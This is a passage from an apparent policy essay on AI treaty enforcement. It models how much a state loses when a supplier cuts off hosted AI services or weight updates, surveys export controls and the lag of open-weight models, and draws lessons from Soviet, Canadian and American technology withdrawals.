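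Tacit knowledge probably matters less in AI than in weapons design. A training program is a precise record of what its authors did, and another engineer can run it. Engineers can also test an idea on a small model in hours, while weapons designers depended on rare and expensive test explosions. The end product is a file of weights, which a recipient can use without knowing how to make it.

Know-how still matters to some extent. Dennis and colleagues observe that developers rarely publish everything another developer would need to repeat their training. Even with the code, someone has to keep thousands of chips working together for months, notice when a run is going wrong and decide which of many possible changes to try. People learn this mostly by doing it. Models that can write and debug code can now replace some of this experience, so a recipient that keeps such a model's weights also keeps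 some of the know-how.

A recipient's engineers keep what they know when a supplier withdraws computing time, but they will also lose touch with the field if they have no large systems to work on. Withdrawing metered compute and withdrawing training therefore reinforce each other as penalties.

Engineers may also take their skills elsewhere, and governments have had trouble preventing this. Manus, a Chinese company that makes AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. In December, Meta agreed to buy it for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Rong reports that in April 2026 the Chinese government ordered the parties to undo the sale, and that Manus announced in August that it was independent again. The engineers in Singapore kept their knowledge even though China had the sale undone.

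American authorities had a similar problem with Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer who founded an AI company in Shanghai. A jury convicted him in January 2026 of stealing trade secrets and economic espionage, though a judge later dismissed the espionage charges. In October the State Department sanctioned his company and four others, and said he had claimed he could reproduce Google's technology, according to *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms* (2026), an Associated Press report. Ding's case involved theft, whereas states in a treaty would share knowledge willingly, but it still shows that sanctions can make knowledge harder to exploit without taking it back.

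When a state is expelled from a joint research programme, its scientists lose access to the laboratory's computers, their colleagues' advice and any unpublished results. They keep what they have learned, along with any code or weights the laboratory let them copy and take home. The longer a state has belonged, the more its scientists have learned and the less it may need the laboratory. A state with API access tends instead to need that access more over time, because its hospitals and ministries can become more dependent on the model with each year of use.

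### Where export law draws the line

Export controls also have to distinguish between giving someone a technology and letting them use it. On 16 October 2026, China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers the overseas deployment of models with restricted technology, but excludes access through APIs, websites, apps and hosted software, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

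Xinhua's *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions* (2026) reproduces the commerce ministry's answers to journalists. The ministry's main test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A company that installs a restricted model on a foreign customer's computers therefore needs a licence. A company that runs the model on its own cloud abroad can get a licence automatically, because the ministry considers the risk easier to control. If foreign customers only send requests to the model, the company needs no licence.

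This is almost the distinction between an irrevocable transfer and a revocable service, except that the draft also exempts lightweight versions of a model that run on a user's own device, even though the user then has a copy. The ministry presumably thinks small models matter less.

A large model falls under China's export restrictions if its training took at least 10^26 operations, if it has at least 2 trillion parameters, if it is among the ten most capable in the world, or if its developer trained it on data the government classes as important. According to *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026), China would ban all exports of models trained on "core data".

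Technology that is already public is exempt. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks among the top ten, but anyone can already download its weights, so Rong expects the new rules to have no real effect on it. The Chinese company Baidu has kept the weights of ERNIE 5.0 private, and the model has more than 2 trillion parameters, so it does not qualify for the exemption.

China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) already requires companies to register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use there, or let a foreign owner take control of it. DeepSeek and MiniMax have completed the process and can release models openly and license them overseas, according to a social media account linked to the state broadcaster and quoted by Stan.

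The ministry also intends to remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced. A treaty could use a similar rule to decide when an old model is safe to hand over, since weights and methods lose value over time.

It also promises to make exports easier among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization when they need the technology for training or sharing. This is perhaps the closest any government has come to tying a technology benefit to membership of an international AI body. But because the benefit is a transfer of technology, if a member later fell out with China, China could refuse the next export licence but could not recover what it had already sent.

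In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure China now proposes. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The United States can still use its export powers to restrict hosted models, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it made Anthropic withdraw two of its hosted models.

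American controls on AI chips are much stricter, and since November 2026 they have also covered renting. Before then, Chinese companies could use advanced chips remotely even though they could not buy them (McQue, 2026, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*). The Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), says its new rule treats remote access more like physical shipments.

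The rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. It also requires licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear the chips could end up elsewhere. Some American-owned buyers are exempt from this second requirement.

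China's draft and the American rule treat remote access differently, but they concern different services. China would let foreigners send requests to a restricted model, who would keep the answers and whatever they can make from them. The United States now restricts the renting of chips, which can leave a customer with a complete model. Seen this way, the American rule is a reasonable response to what customers can keep after renting chips, and a treaty that counted computing time as fully revocable would be mistaken.

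The rule also shows how a notice period can weaken a cut-off. Data centres have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, to get a licence or end access, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis: US rule on Nov 19 closes remote-access loophole* (2026). In 90 days, the cluster of 10,000 chips described earlier could perform about 3 × 10^25 operations, roughly one and a half times as many as it took to train GPT-4. A customer that started training a model on the day the rule came out could finish it and copy the weights before losing access.

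## How large is the penalty of being cut off?

When a supplier stops a service, the recipient loses the difference between that service and the best substitute, for as long as the difference lasts. In *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025) show that economists can model such threats with simple tools. The model below is an original illustration that uses a little algebra to show what makes the loss large or small, and its numbers are not estimates for any real treaty.

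### The loss in one formula

The model has four quantities.

- b is what the service is worth to the recipient each year.
- o is what the recipient's outside option is worth each year.
- δ is the discount factor, which measures how much the recipient cares about the future. If δ is 0.9, a benefit next year counts for nine tenths as much as the same benefit now.
- L is the number of years from the violation to the end of access.

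For the first L years the recipient gets b, just as it would if it had complied. After that it gets o instead, so it loses b − o every year. Discounting each of these losses to the day of the violation and adding them up gives

δ^L × (b − o) / (1 − δ).

As in the trust game, the threat works only if this loss is larger than what the recipient expects to gain from a violation.

Suppose b = 10, o = 6, δ = 0.9 and L = 2. The recipient loses 10 − 6 = 4 a year, starting two years after the violation. If the losses continue forever, their total discounted value is 4 / 0.1 = 40 when they begin, or 0.9² × 40 = 32.4 at the time of the violation. A government would therefore comply if it expected to gain 20 from a secret training run, but not if it expected to gain 40.

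Now suppose a better substitute appears and o rises to 9. The service is as good as before, but the loss falls to 8.1, a quarter of what it was.

An article published by the IMF (2026) makes a similar point about finance. American officials take comfort in China's small share of the world's financial services, but a medium-sized economy can resist much of a dominant power's pressure if an alternative provider has even 10% of the market. Similarly, o depends on how good the best available AI model is, and hardly at all on how many people use it now.

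The formula treats the gap between b and o as permanent, but a recipient would presumably keep looking for something better. If it closed a tenth of the remaining gap each year after losing access, the loss would be 17.1 instead of 32.4. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) describes a study of energy sanctions and the German economy that accounted for this kind of adjustment. The study varied how easily firms could replace one input with another to separate short-run from long-run effects.

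The formula also assumes that the supplier will carry out the threat, whatever that costs it.

### Slow detection and the rush before the cut

Delay makes the penalty smaller, because the recipient discounts later losses more heavily. It also gives the recipient more time to benefit from the violation. Suppose a secret project is worth 5 a year to the recipient, and inspectors shut it down on the day the supplier ends access.

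| Years until access ends (L) | Loss from the cut-off | Gain from the violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 32.4 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 23.6 | 20.5 |
| 10 | 13.9 | 32.6 |

The threat still works if inspectors need five years to find the project, but not if they need six.

The threat of a cut-off is a much weaker deterrent if the recipient keeps what it has built. A secretly trained model that stays worth 5 a year has a total value of 50, but the recipient loses only 40 even if it is cut off immediately. With a two-year delay, the threat deters only violations with a lasting value of less than 3.24 a year. Inspectors would therefore have to find a training run before it ends, or the treaty would need some way to make the recipient give up the finished model.

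In practice nobody knows how long detection will take. If inspectors have a one-in-ten chance of finding the project each year, they need ten years on average, but the recipient's expected loss is 18.9, compared with 13.9 if detection were certain to take ten years. The recipient loses so much more from early discovery than from late discovery that even a small chance of being caught soon raises the expected loss.

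The recipient can also use the delay to prepare. In the earlier example, it closed a tenth of the gap each year after losing access, and the loss was 17.1. If it starts closing the gap on the day of the violation instead, the loss is 13.8.

The recipient may also use the service more heavily while it can, finishing projects and saving answers before the supplier suspects anything. If this stored work raises what it has after the cut from 6 to 8 a year for three years, its loss falls modestly, from 32.4 to 28.0. A rush to use metered compute could do more damage, because a recipient allowed to use a year's allowance in two months could put all of it into one training run.

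A supplier can limit the rush by setting a weekly or monthly allowance that the recipient cannot save up. The recipient could then change what it uses the service for, but not how much it uses. A supplier might also notice a sudden jump in use and ask about it, although a ministry launching a new hospital system would cause the same jump. A notice period makes the rush larger because it lengthens L.

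### When the recipient holds the weights

Suppose the supplier sends the recipient a copy of the newest weights every year instead of running the model for it. After a violation, the supplier stops sending new weights, and the recipient keeps the last version it received.

The newest version is always worth 10. An old version loses a fixed share of its value each year as rivals and partners move on to newer ones. The outside option is worth 6, and the recipient switches to it once the old version is worth no more than that.

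If the share is 20%, the old copy is worth 8 in the first year without an update and 6.4 in the second. In the third it would be worth 5.12, so the recipient switches. The recipient loses 2 in the first year, 3.6 in the second and 4 in every later year. With the same discount factor and delay as before, the total discounted loss is about 30.5.

| Value an old copy loses each year | Year in which the recipient switches | Loss from missing updates |
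|---|---|---|
| 20% | Third | 30.5 |
| 10% | Fifth | 27.3 |
| 5% | Tenth | 22.1 |
| 1% | 51st | 7.4 |
| None | Never | 0 |

A recipient of the hosted service would lose 32.4. While the frontier moves fast, a state with its own copy loses almost as much as a state with an API account, because the copy is soon out of date. The penalty shrinks if the frontier slows, because the copy then becomes a good replacement for the service, and it disappears if models stop improving.

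This penalty exists only if the treaty promises updates after the first copy. Each version is an irrevocable transfer, but the supply of new versions is a revocable service that the supplier can withdraw.

Many of the proposals aim to slow the development of the most powerful models. If a treaty succeeds in this, its members have less to lose by breaking it, because old copies of models keep their value longer. In the table, the penalty for states that hold weights falls by more than a quarter when old copies lose 5% of their value each year instead of 20%.

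A hosted service avoids this problem, because the recipient has no copy to fall back on. But slower progress at the frontier may also let the substitutes catch up. If a treaty sets a ceiling on training compute, developers below the ceiling can keep improving their models until they reach it, and developers outside the treaty can go further. The outside option then rises towards b, and when it reaches 9, the service penalty has fallen to 8.1. If every developer had to stop on the same day, the gap would stay the same.

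If substitutes are already good, having a copy of the weights does little to reduce the penalty. With an outside option of 9 and ageing of 5% a year, a state that holds the weights loses 7.7 when it is cut off, and a state with an API account loses 8.1.

### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

The best substitute for one company's hosted model is often another company's. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in October 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on a widely used index of AI ability, just behind two other models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A state that lost access to only one of these companies would lose very little. But all three are American, so the US government could in principle cut off access to all of them. The state's best alternative would then be an open-weight model, and most of the leading ones are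 Chinese.

Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the index, has measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date when the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This method is generous to open models, because it treats them as having caught up if they come out ahead in at least 5% of simulated re-estimates of the scores. If the open model must have the higher score, the lag is six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026.

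Others have used different tests. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, and then a model from another Chinese company in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Barry did the same in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using a version of Epoch AI's index. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, combines 17 tests and separates those with public questions from those with secret ones. The newest general figures are in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

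| Source | What it measured | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
| CAISI | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | General ability of GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Tests with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Tests with secret questions | 8 to 10 months |
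| AISI | Hacking, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General ability, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |

The differences probably stem partly from how developers prepare for tests. Open models do worse when the questions are secret, and both Epoch AI and the LessWrong post suggest that their developers tune them more heavily for well-known public tests. The post speculates that the gap on real work is even larger. It also notes that secret tests may make open models look worse than they are, because testers often run them through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and those companies sometimes run the models badly. According to Epoch AI, leading American companies do not release all of their best models, so the true gap may be larger than the one between published models. But a treaty recipient would lose only the models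 that the supplier offers.

Estimates of the trend also differ. The LessWrong post finds that the gap has grown since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports in December that the gap has "broadly held" since July. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) finds no sign that closed models are pulling further ahead. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, so at least the longest lags seem to have shortened. A reasonable guess for the end of 2026 is about half a year, with less on popular tests and more on unfamiliar work.

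The lag also depends on whose models a state is willing to use. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, almost twice as far behind as Kimi.

If the lag between open models and the frontier is steady, it is also the time for which a copied frontier model stays ahead of what anyone can download. If open models always reach the frontier's level after six months, a state that stops receiving updates will hold a copy no better than a free model six months later. GPT-5.5 scored 158 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October. A state with a copy of GPT-5.5 and no updates would thus have fallen at least 8 points behind in half a year, and 8 points was the average gap between open and closed models in the spring. At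 that speed, an old copy loses its advantage within the first year of the model above, so holding it hardly reduces the penalty.

But the LessWrong post points out that the data show only how long open models took to match earlier closed models, and that nobody can yet measure how long they will take to match today's best closed model.

The lag also limits how old the models supplied under a treaty can be. A supplier that offered members only year-old models, perhaps for safety reasons, would offer less than they could download for free. Dennis and colleagues warn that benefit-sharing may be redundant if markets spread AI widely and quickly anyway. Withdrawing a redundant benefit would not penalize a member.

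### Why months are not value

The formula needs the difference in value between the service and its substitute, and a lag in months does not provide it.

The same lag leaves a model further behind when progress is fast. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. The limit for closed models has doubled about every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as models that lag them by 4.4 months. If the doubling took 11 months, the same lag would mean tasks only 1.32 times as long.

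A lag can grow while the gap in ability stays the same. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot AI released its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December. The lag would have grown by those 29 days even if no company had released anything in the meantime. A short lag also doesn't mean that the best closed model is close in ability. The blog post *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026 GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis index, only 3.4 months after a closed model had reached that level. The best closed model by then scored 60.

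The gap also varies widely from task to task. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall, but on one set of difficult school mathematics problems it scored 98.6%, compared with 100% for GPT-5.5. On a test of rewriting a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose GPT-5.5 is worth 10 a year and GLM-5.2's value is proportional to its score. For a recipient that needs only the mathematics, the outside option is worth 9.86 a year and the loss from a cut-off is 1.1. For a recipient that needs only the programming, the outside option is worth about 5.3 a year and the loss is 37.7. Both figures compare the same two models on the same date, so the losses differ because of the task. Real value is not proportional to test scores, and a program that passes 42% of its checks may be worth nothing.

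Hacking is another area where a short lag can accompany a large difference in ability. Raschka estimates that Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when it was released in July 2026. But Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that it scored 32.2% in a joint test by CAISI (2026) and AISI, while leading American models averaged 76.2%.

Value can also rise in steps, as models become able to do jobs that earlier ones could not. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic rich. R1 was 130 days behind at its release, not much more than Kimi K3, so a treaty supplier could not have told from the change in lag how much its customers' outside option had improved. Mozilla estimates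 that open and closed models are both good enough for tasks of less than eight hours, and that closed models are ahead only on longer ones, so a recipient without such long tasks would lose little if cut off.

Open models are also cheaper, which raises the outside option further. For tasks that both models could solve every time, AISI paid $15.17 per task with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and estimated $6.12 with GLM-5.2. With an older pair, the figures were $12.50 for the closed model and $0.28 for the open one. Still, many customers pay for quality. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on OpenRouter, which provides access to many companies' models, found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7% more use. Customers tended to use closed models for high-value work and open models for cheap, high-volume work. *The Price of Progress* (2025) similarly found that open models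 offered the best performance at low and middle prices, while closed models did so at the highest prices.

A state's spending on a service is therefore a poor guide to how much it would lose if cut off. *Geoeconomic Stress and European Defence Readiness* (2026) makes this point about military supplies, where a large volume of trade may matter little if the goods are easy to replace, while a small volume matters a great deal if it includes a certified part that nobody else makes. A health ministry might spend millions on a model that summarises letters and replace it within weeks. A small security agency that uses the best closed model to find flaws in its own software would have much more trouble finding a substitute.

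The outside option also requires computing power. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot AI had to stop accepting subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of capacity. States that lost access to American models at the same time might find the Chinese services full, and only states with chips could run the weights themselves.

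For translation, office work and school lessons, o is probably close to b by now, so withdrawing the service would be a weak penalty for any state that has chips or can rent them. The gap is still wide for long programming projects and cyber defence. A government with a secret AI project would care about both uses, which gives the supplier more leverage, but such a government is also more likely than most to have capable models of its own.

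### The first days after a cut-off

Even a recipient with a good outside option has to switch to it. If switching costs 10, the value of a year of the service in the model, it adds 8.1 to the loss after a two-year delay. This makes little difference to deterrence when the outside option is poor, but it doubles the penalty when the outside option is worth 9 a year.

Italy's ban on ChatGPT in spring 2023 provides a rare measurement of the first days after a cutoff. The country's data protection authority imposed the ban over the use of personal data. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered, while the use of tools for getting around internet blocks increased.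 *Beyond Code* (2025), which used a different measure of productivity, found that Italian programmers produced 6.4% less during the ban, with no significant difference after it ended.

The estimates are far apart, but neither suggests a lasting collapse. The model predicts this for users with a good outside option, which the Italians had. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) points out that GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that also used OpenAI's technology, remained available. The ban came suddenly, so nobody could save answers beforehand, and a state that had planned its violation would be better prepared. On the other hand, a hospital that has built a foreign model into its records system cannot get round a block in a few minutes, as a programmer at home can.

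## What happened when earlier suppliers withdrew?

Italy's ban on ChatGPT lasted about a month, and programmers could get round it. Some governments have lost foreign technology for much longer. The Soviet Union recalled its experts from China in 1960, Canada cut off nuclear cooperation with India after India's 1974 nuclear test, and the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 fighter programme in 2019. Each recipient had come to rely on a supplier that then withdrew, and each had some chance to anticipate the withdrawal. However, none of these three cases involved AI, and none of the recipients belonged to anything like the proposed treaties.

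### The Soviet withdrawal from China

Chinese and Soviet archives that opened long afterwards have made the nuclear part of this story fairly clear. The two governments signed six agreements on nuclear science and industry between 1954 and 1958, according to *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012). By 1958 China had a Soviet research reactor and a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator. In an October 1957 agreement, the Soviet Union also promised uranium enrichment equipment and a teaching model of an atomic bomb, with blueprints.

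The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had domestic reasons for this generosity. His rivals had tried to remove him in June 1957, and Mao Zedong had quickly taken his side. The bomb agreement was therefore largely a reward for support Mao had already given, and it did little to bind China's future conduct.

Between July 1955 and the end of 1959, the Soviet Union sent 233 experts to help design and build China's nuclear industry, and about 260 Chinese received training. Other counts are higher, probably because they include more kinds of work. Russian sources give 640 specialists for the whole nuclear programme, and a former Chinese vice minister remembered more than 1,000 in his ministry.

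Each Soviet expert could lecture only on the part of a 1951 bomb design he had been responsible for, and Soviet leaders refused to share a newer design. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who oversaw the Chinese programme, thought the Soviet Union wanted China to copy outdated equipment and stay well behind. An AI supplier that hands over only old models would be following the same policy.

Relations soured in the summer of 1958, when China shelled Jinmen, an island held by Taiwan, without consulting the Soviet Union. An American Sidewinder missile then landed in China without exploding, and the Chinese would not let Soviet engineers examine it. Khrushchev withdrew an offer of technical material on a new Soviet missile. Several months later China reluctantly handed over the Sidewinder, but its heat-seeking sensor was missing. If the withdrawn offer contributed to the handover, this was the only time in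 this history that the threat of losing aid won a concession from China.

The Soviet leadership took a larger step on 20 June 1959, when it wrote to China that it was suspending delivery of the teaching model. According to a later Russian account, the model had been waiting for months in sealed railway wagons. Shen and Xia think Khrushchev meant the suspension as a warning, because other military aid continued and the Soviet government sent more specialists that September. But the Soviet leadership did not say in the letter what China should change. It gave the test-ban talks with the United States and Britain as the reason for the suspension, and suggested discussing the matter again in two years.

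China's leaders decided to build the bomb on their own. In July, Prime Minister Zhou Enlai told officials to plan for eight years of work, and the project was later code-named 596 after the date of the letter, June 1959. A secretary at the Soviet embassy in Beijing considered the suspension a blunder, because it came too late to stop the Chinese programme and left the Soviet Union with no leverage.

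In the summer of 1960 the Soviet Union recalled the experts. China's *People's Daily* reported in 1963 that 1,390 people had left, and that the Soviet side had cancelled 343 contracts and abandoned 257 projects in science and technology. These figures cover all fields. The nuclear specialists had all left by 23 August 1960, and they took important blueprints with them, although some left documents for their Chinese colleagues.

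They also left work unfinished. The Soviet Union had promised to help with 30 nuclear industrial projects, and by September 1960 only nine were complete. Another nine had to shut down because they lacked Soviet equipment and materials. Chinese engineers often had to start over because they had not yet mastered the key technology.

China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964, a little over four years after the last Soviet nuclear specialist left. In 1959 the responsible ministry had planned to master the technology in five years and have bombs in stock in eight, so the programme was roughly on schedule. Shen and Xia conclude that the withdrawal slowed China down, perhaps considerably, but also that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the earlier aid. Nobody can say how long the delay was, because nobody knows when the bomb would have been ready if the experts had stayed.

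The threat had little chance of working by 1959. In the previous section's model, China's outside option was to finish the bomb alone, and Soviet aid had made that option much better. More aid would only have sped up work that China could now probably complete anyway. Shen and Xia suggest that the withdrawal may even have strengthened Mao's determination to have a bomb.

### What lasted in the steel plants

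The same withdrawal interrupted a much larger programme of civilian aid, in a way that lets economists measure what each kind of transfer was worth afterwards. In the 1950s the Soviet Union helped China build the "156 Projects" (139 in the end), most of them in heavy industry. Together they were worth about 45% of China's 1949 GDP. *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026) traces the programme's 304 steel plants over four decades.

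Every plant was supposed to get modern Soviet machinery and about three years of training from Soviet experts. The training covered science for the engineers, planning and quality control for the supervisors, and use of the new machines for the technicians. But fires, floods and railway accidents destroyed some of the equipment on the Soviet side, and the experts' interpreters needed longer than expected to learn Chinese. Meanwhile, the plants opened with old Chinese equipment. When the Soviet Union stopped its aid in 1960, 98 plants had received machinery and training, 91 had received only machinery, and 115 had received neither.

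Three plants meant to copy the same Soviet works show how arbitrary the effects of withdrawal could be. Baotou got its blast furnace and then its experts. Tangshan got its furnace, but the experts had to go home before they reached the plant. Fire destroyed Taiyuan's furnace before it left the Soviet Union. An American specialist who visited in the early 1960s found careful quality control and good steel at Baotou. At Tangshan he found workers copying Soviet designs without understanding them and producing enormous amounts of scrap. Taiyuan was still using its old equipment.

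Giorcelli and Li estimate the effects with an equation that, in simplified form, is

log output = plant effect + year effect + β × equipment + γ × know-how + error.

"Equipment" is 1 if a plant received Soviet machinery and 0 otherwise, and "know-how" is 1 if the plant also received training. The plant effect removes permanent differences between plants, and the year effect removes anything that affected all of them in a given year. β measures how much more a plant with only machinery produced than a plant with neither, and γ measures how much training added to that. Both have a separate value for each year, from five years before the transfer to 40 years after it.

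The comparison is fair only if the three groups would otherwise have developed in the same way. They had similar output, productivity and workforces just before the transfers, and their output had followed the same trend over the previous five years. The government also did not later give the more fortunate plants noticeably more raw materials or loans.

Plants that received only machinery produced no more than the others for the first two years, presumably because they were still learning to use it. Their advantage reached 12% after seven years and then declined. After 20 years it was no longer statistically significant.

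Training had a different effect, which grew over time. Plants that received both machinery and training produced 7.9% more than plants with machinery alone after two years, 19.1% more after 20 years and 48.7% more after 40. Their advantage in productivity grew almost identically, so they were not simply using more workers or coal.

The trained plants did better partly because of small improvements. Soviet experts had taught them a sampling method that cut the time to check the chemistry of molten metal from 50 minutes to two. They also maintained their machines better and had fewer breakdowns. But their ability to replace Soviet equipment when it became obsolete may have mattered more. In the 1960s and 1970s, with little access to foreign technology, they were more likely to adopt newer steelmaking processes and furnaces. They also opened schools for their technicians and ran courses for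 engineers, including engineers from related firms. Suppliers and customers of the trained plants produced about 20% more than those linked to plants that had received only machinery.

Know-how lost its value slowly, and it also allowed the plants to renew everything else they had received. A state that keeps trained AI researchers after a cut-off might likewise be able to build a successor to an outdated model, provided it has the computing power.

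The steel evidence has limits. No plant received training without machinery, so the study cannot show how much know-how helps a recipient that lacks modern equipment. China was a command economy until the 1980s, and managers had reasons to exaggerate their output, although Giorcelli and Li used internal reports that other plants in the industry checked. They also cite Heblich and colleagues, who found that counties hosting the 156 Projects had lost their advantage over similar counties by 2010 because they had specialised too much, though a plant can keep its lead over its neighbours even as the whole region falls behind.

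The withdrawal also hurt the plants that were still waiting. Output at the 115 plants that received neither transfer stayed mostly flat for decades. So the Soviet Union could do real harm by refusing to deliver what it still owed, but it had no leverage over the 98 plants it had finished.

### Canada and India

Canada gave India a research reactor, CIRUS, that started up in July 1960. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2006), Canada and the United States each supplied half of the first load of uranium, and the United States also supplied the heavy water. In return, India promised to use the reactor and its nuclear material only for peaceful purposes.

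Canada was also helping India to generate electricity. DiaNuke's *Exporting Disaster* describes a 1963 agreement for a 200-megawatt power reactor in Rajasthan, a copy of a Canadian reactor that did not enter service until 1967. A second reactor followed at the same site, with Indian companies and agencies doing more of the work. The CCNR (1996), a Canadian group that campaigns on nuclear issues, estimated that Indian content was 55% in the first reactor and 75% in the second.

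In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from CIRUS. Canada suspended cooperation, and the two governments spent two years discussing stricter safeguards. When the talks failed, Canada formally ended cooperation in May 1976 (Martin, *Canadian Nuclear Cooperation with India & Pakistan*).

India kept CIRUS, which was still running in 1996. It also kept the designs for Canada's power reactors, and the Carnegie Endowment found in 2006 that many of India's existing and planned reactors used them. But it lost help with the second Rajasthan reactor, which was still under construction, along with future equipment and advice.

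India finished the second reactor itself, but slowly. Construction had begun 32 months after construction of the first, which entered commercial operation in December 1973. At the same pace, the second would have been ready in about August 1976, but it began commercial operation in April 1981, more than four and a half years later. Canada's departure may not explain the whole delay, since large reactors often run late for other reasons. Running at 60% of its capacity during those years, the reactor would have generated about 5 billion kilowatt-hours, which is roughly the electricity lost to the delay.

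The two reactors also needed repairs as they aged. India shut both down in 1994 to examine the tubes that hold the fuel, and the second needed at least three years of work. Martin, who campaigned against Canadian reactor exports, argues that without Canadian cooperation India would probably have had to close both. If so, maintenance was a revocable service that still mattered two decades after the test, although the reactors were irrevocable transfers. But this is a campaigner's judgement, and India's completion of the second reactor gives some reason to doubt it.

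In 1971 Canadian Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau warned Indira Gandhi in a letter that Canada would have to reassess its cooperation if India used Canadian-supplied material or facilities to develop a nuclear explosive. Gandhi replied, in effect, that there was no need to discuss a hypothetical case. India went ahead with a test and called it a "peaceful" nuclear explosion, so it could maintain that it had kept its promise. India now admits that it was testing a weapon design.

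A promise to reassess cooperation is a weak threat, and the wording of the original bargain allowed India to make an excuse. Even a precise threat might have failed, because India already had the reactor and the plutonium. Canada could not prevent the test by withdrawing, and India could replace the help Canada could still withhold, though this would take some years. An AI treaty would face much the same problem if it banned certain uses of a model after giving members the weights.

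After the Indian explosion, Canada also demanded stricter safeguards from Pakistan, which had not tested a nuclear device, and ended cooperation in December 1976 when the talks failed. This was prudent from Canada's point of view, but from Pakistan's, it lost a benefit because its supplier had changed the terms after another state's violation. A state deciding whether to rely on a foreign supplier would be wise to consider this case.

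Canada's ban on nuclear sales to India lasted for decades, but India tested more weapons in 1998 and kept its arsenal. Canada ended the ban because it wanted the business and India had become an important customer. In November 2012 the two prime ministers announced that Canadian firms would be able to sell uranium and reactors to India again, according to NDTV's *Canada to allow civil nuclear trade with India, no timeline* (2012). The agreement has since come into effect.

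### Turkey and the F-35

Turkey had less in its possession when its supplier withdrew. It joined the development of the F-35, an American-led stealth fighter, in 2002 and planned to buy as many as 100 (Newdick, 2026, *Turkey’s F-35 Comeback Bid Still Hinges On Getting Rid Of Russian S-400s*). It formally accepted its first aircraft at a ceremony in Texas in June 2018. But the aircraft built for Turkey stayed in the United States, where Turkish pilots were training, so the American government could keep the aircraft by not letting them leave.

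Turkey was also a manufacturer, and its companies had about 6% to 7% of the programme's industrial work. They made more than 900 components, including parts of the fuselage, landing gear and engine. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan has said that Turkey invested $1.4 billion before its participation ended, and ABC News' *Trump says Turkey has agreed to remove Russian defense systems* (2026) repeats the figure. This investment comes closer to a pledge in the strict sense than anything China or India had put up, because Turkey had paid the money and stood to lose it.

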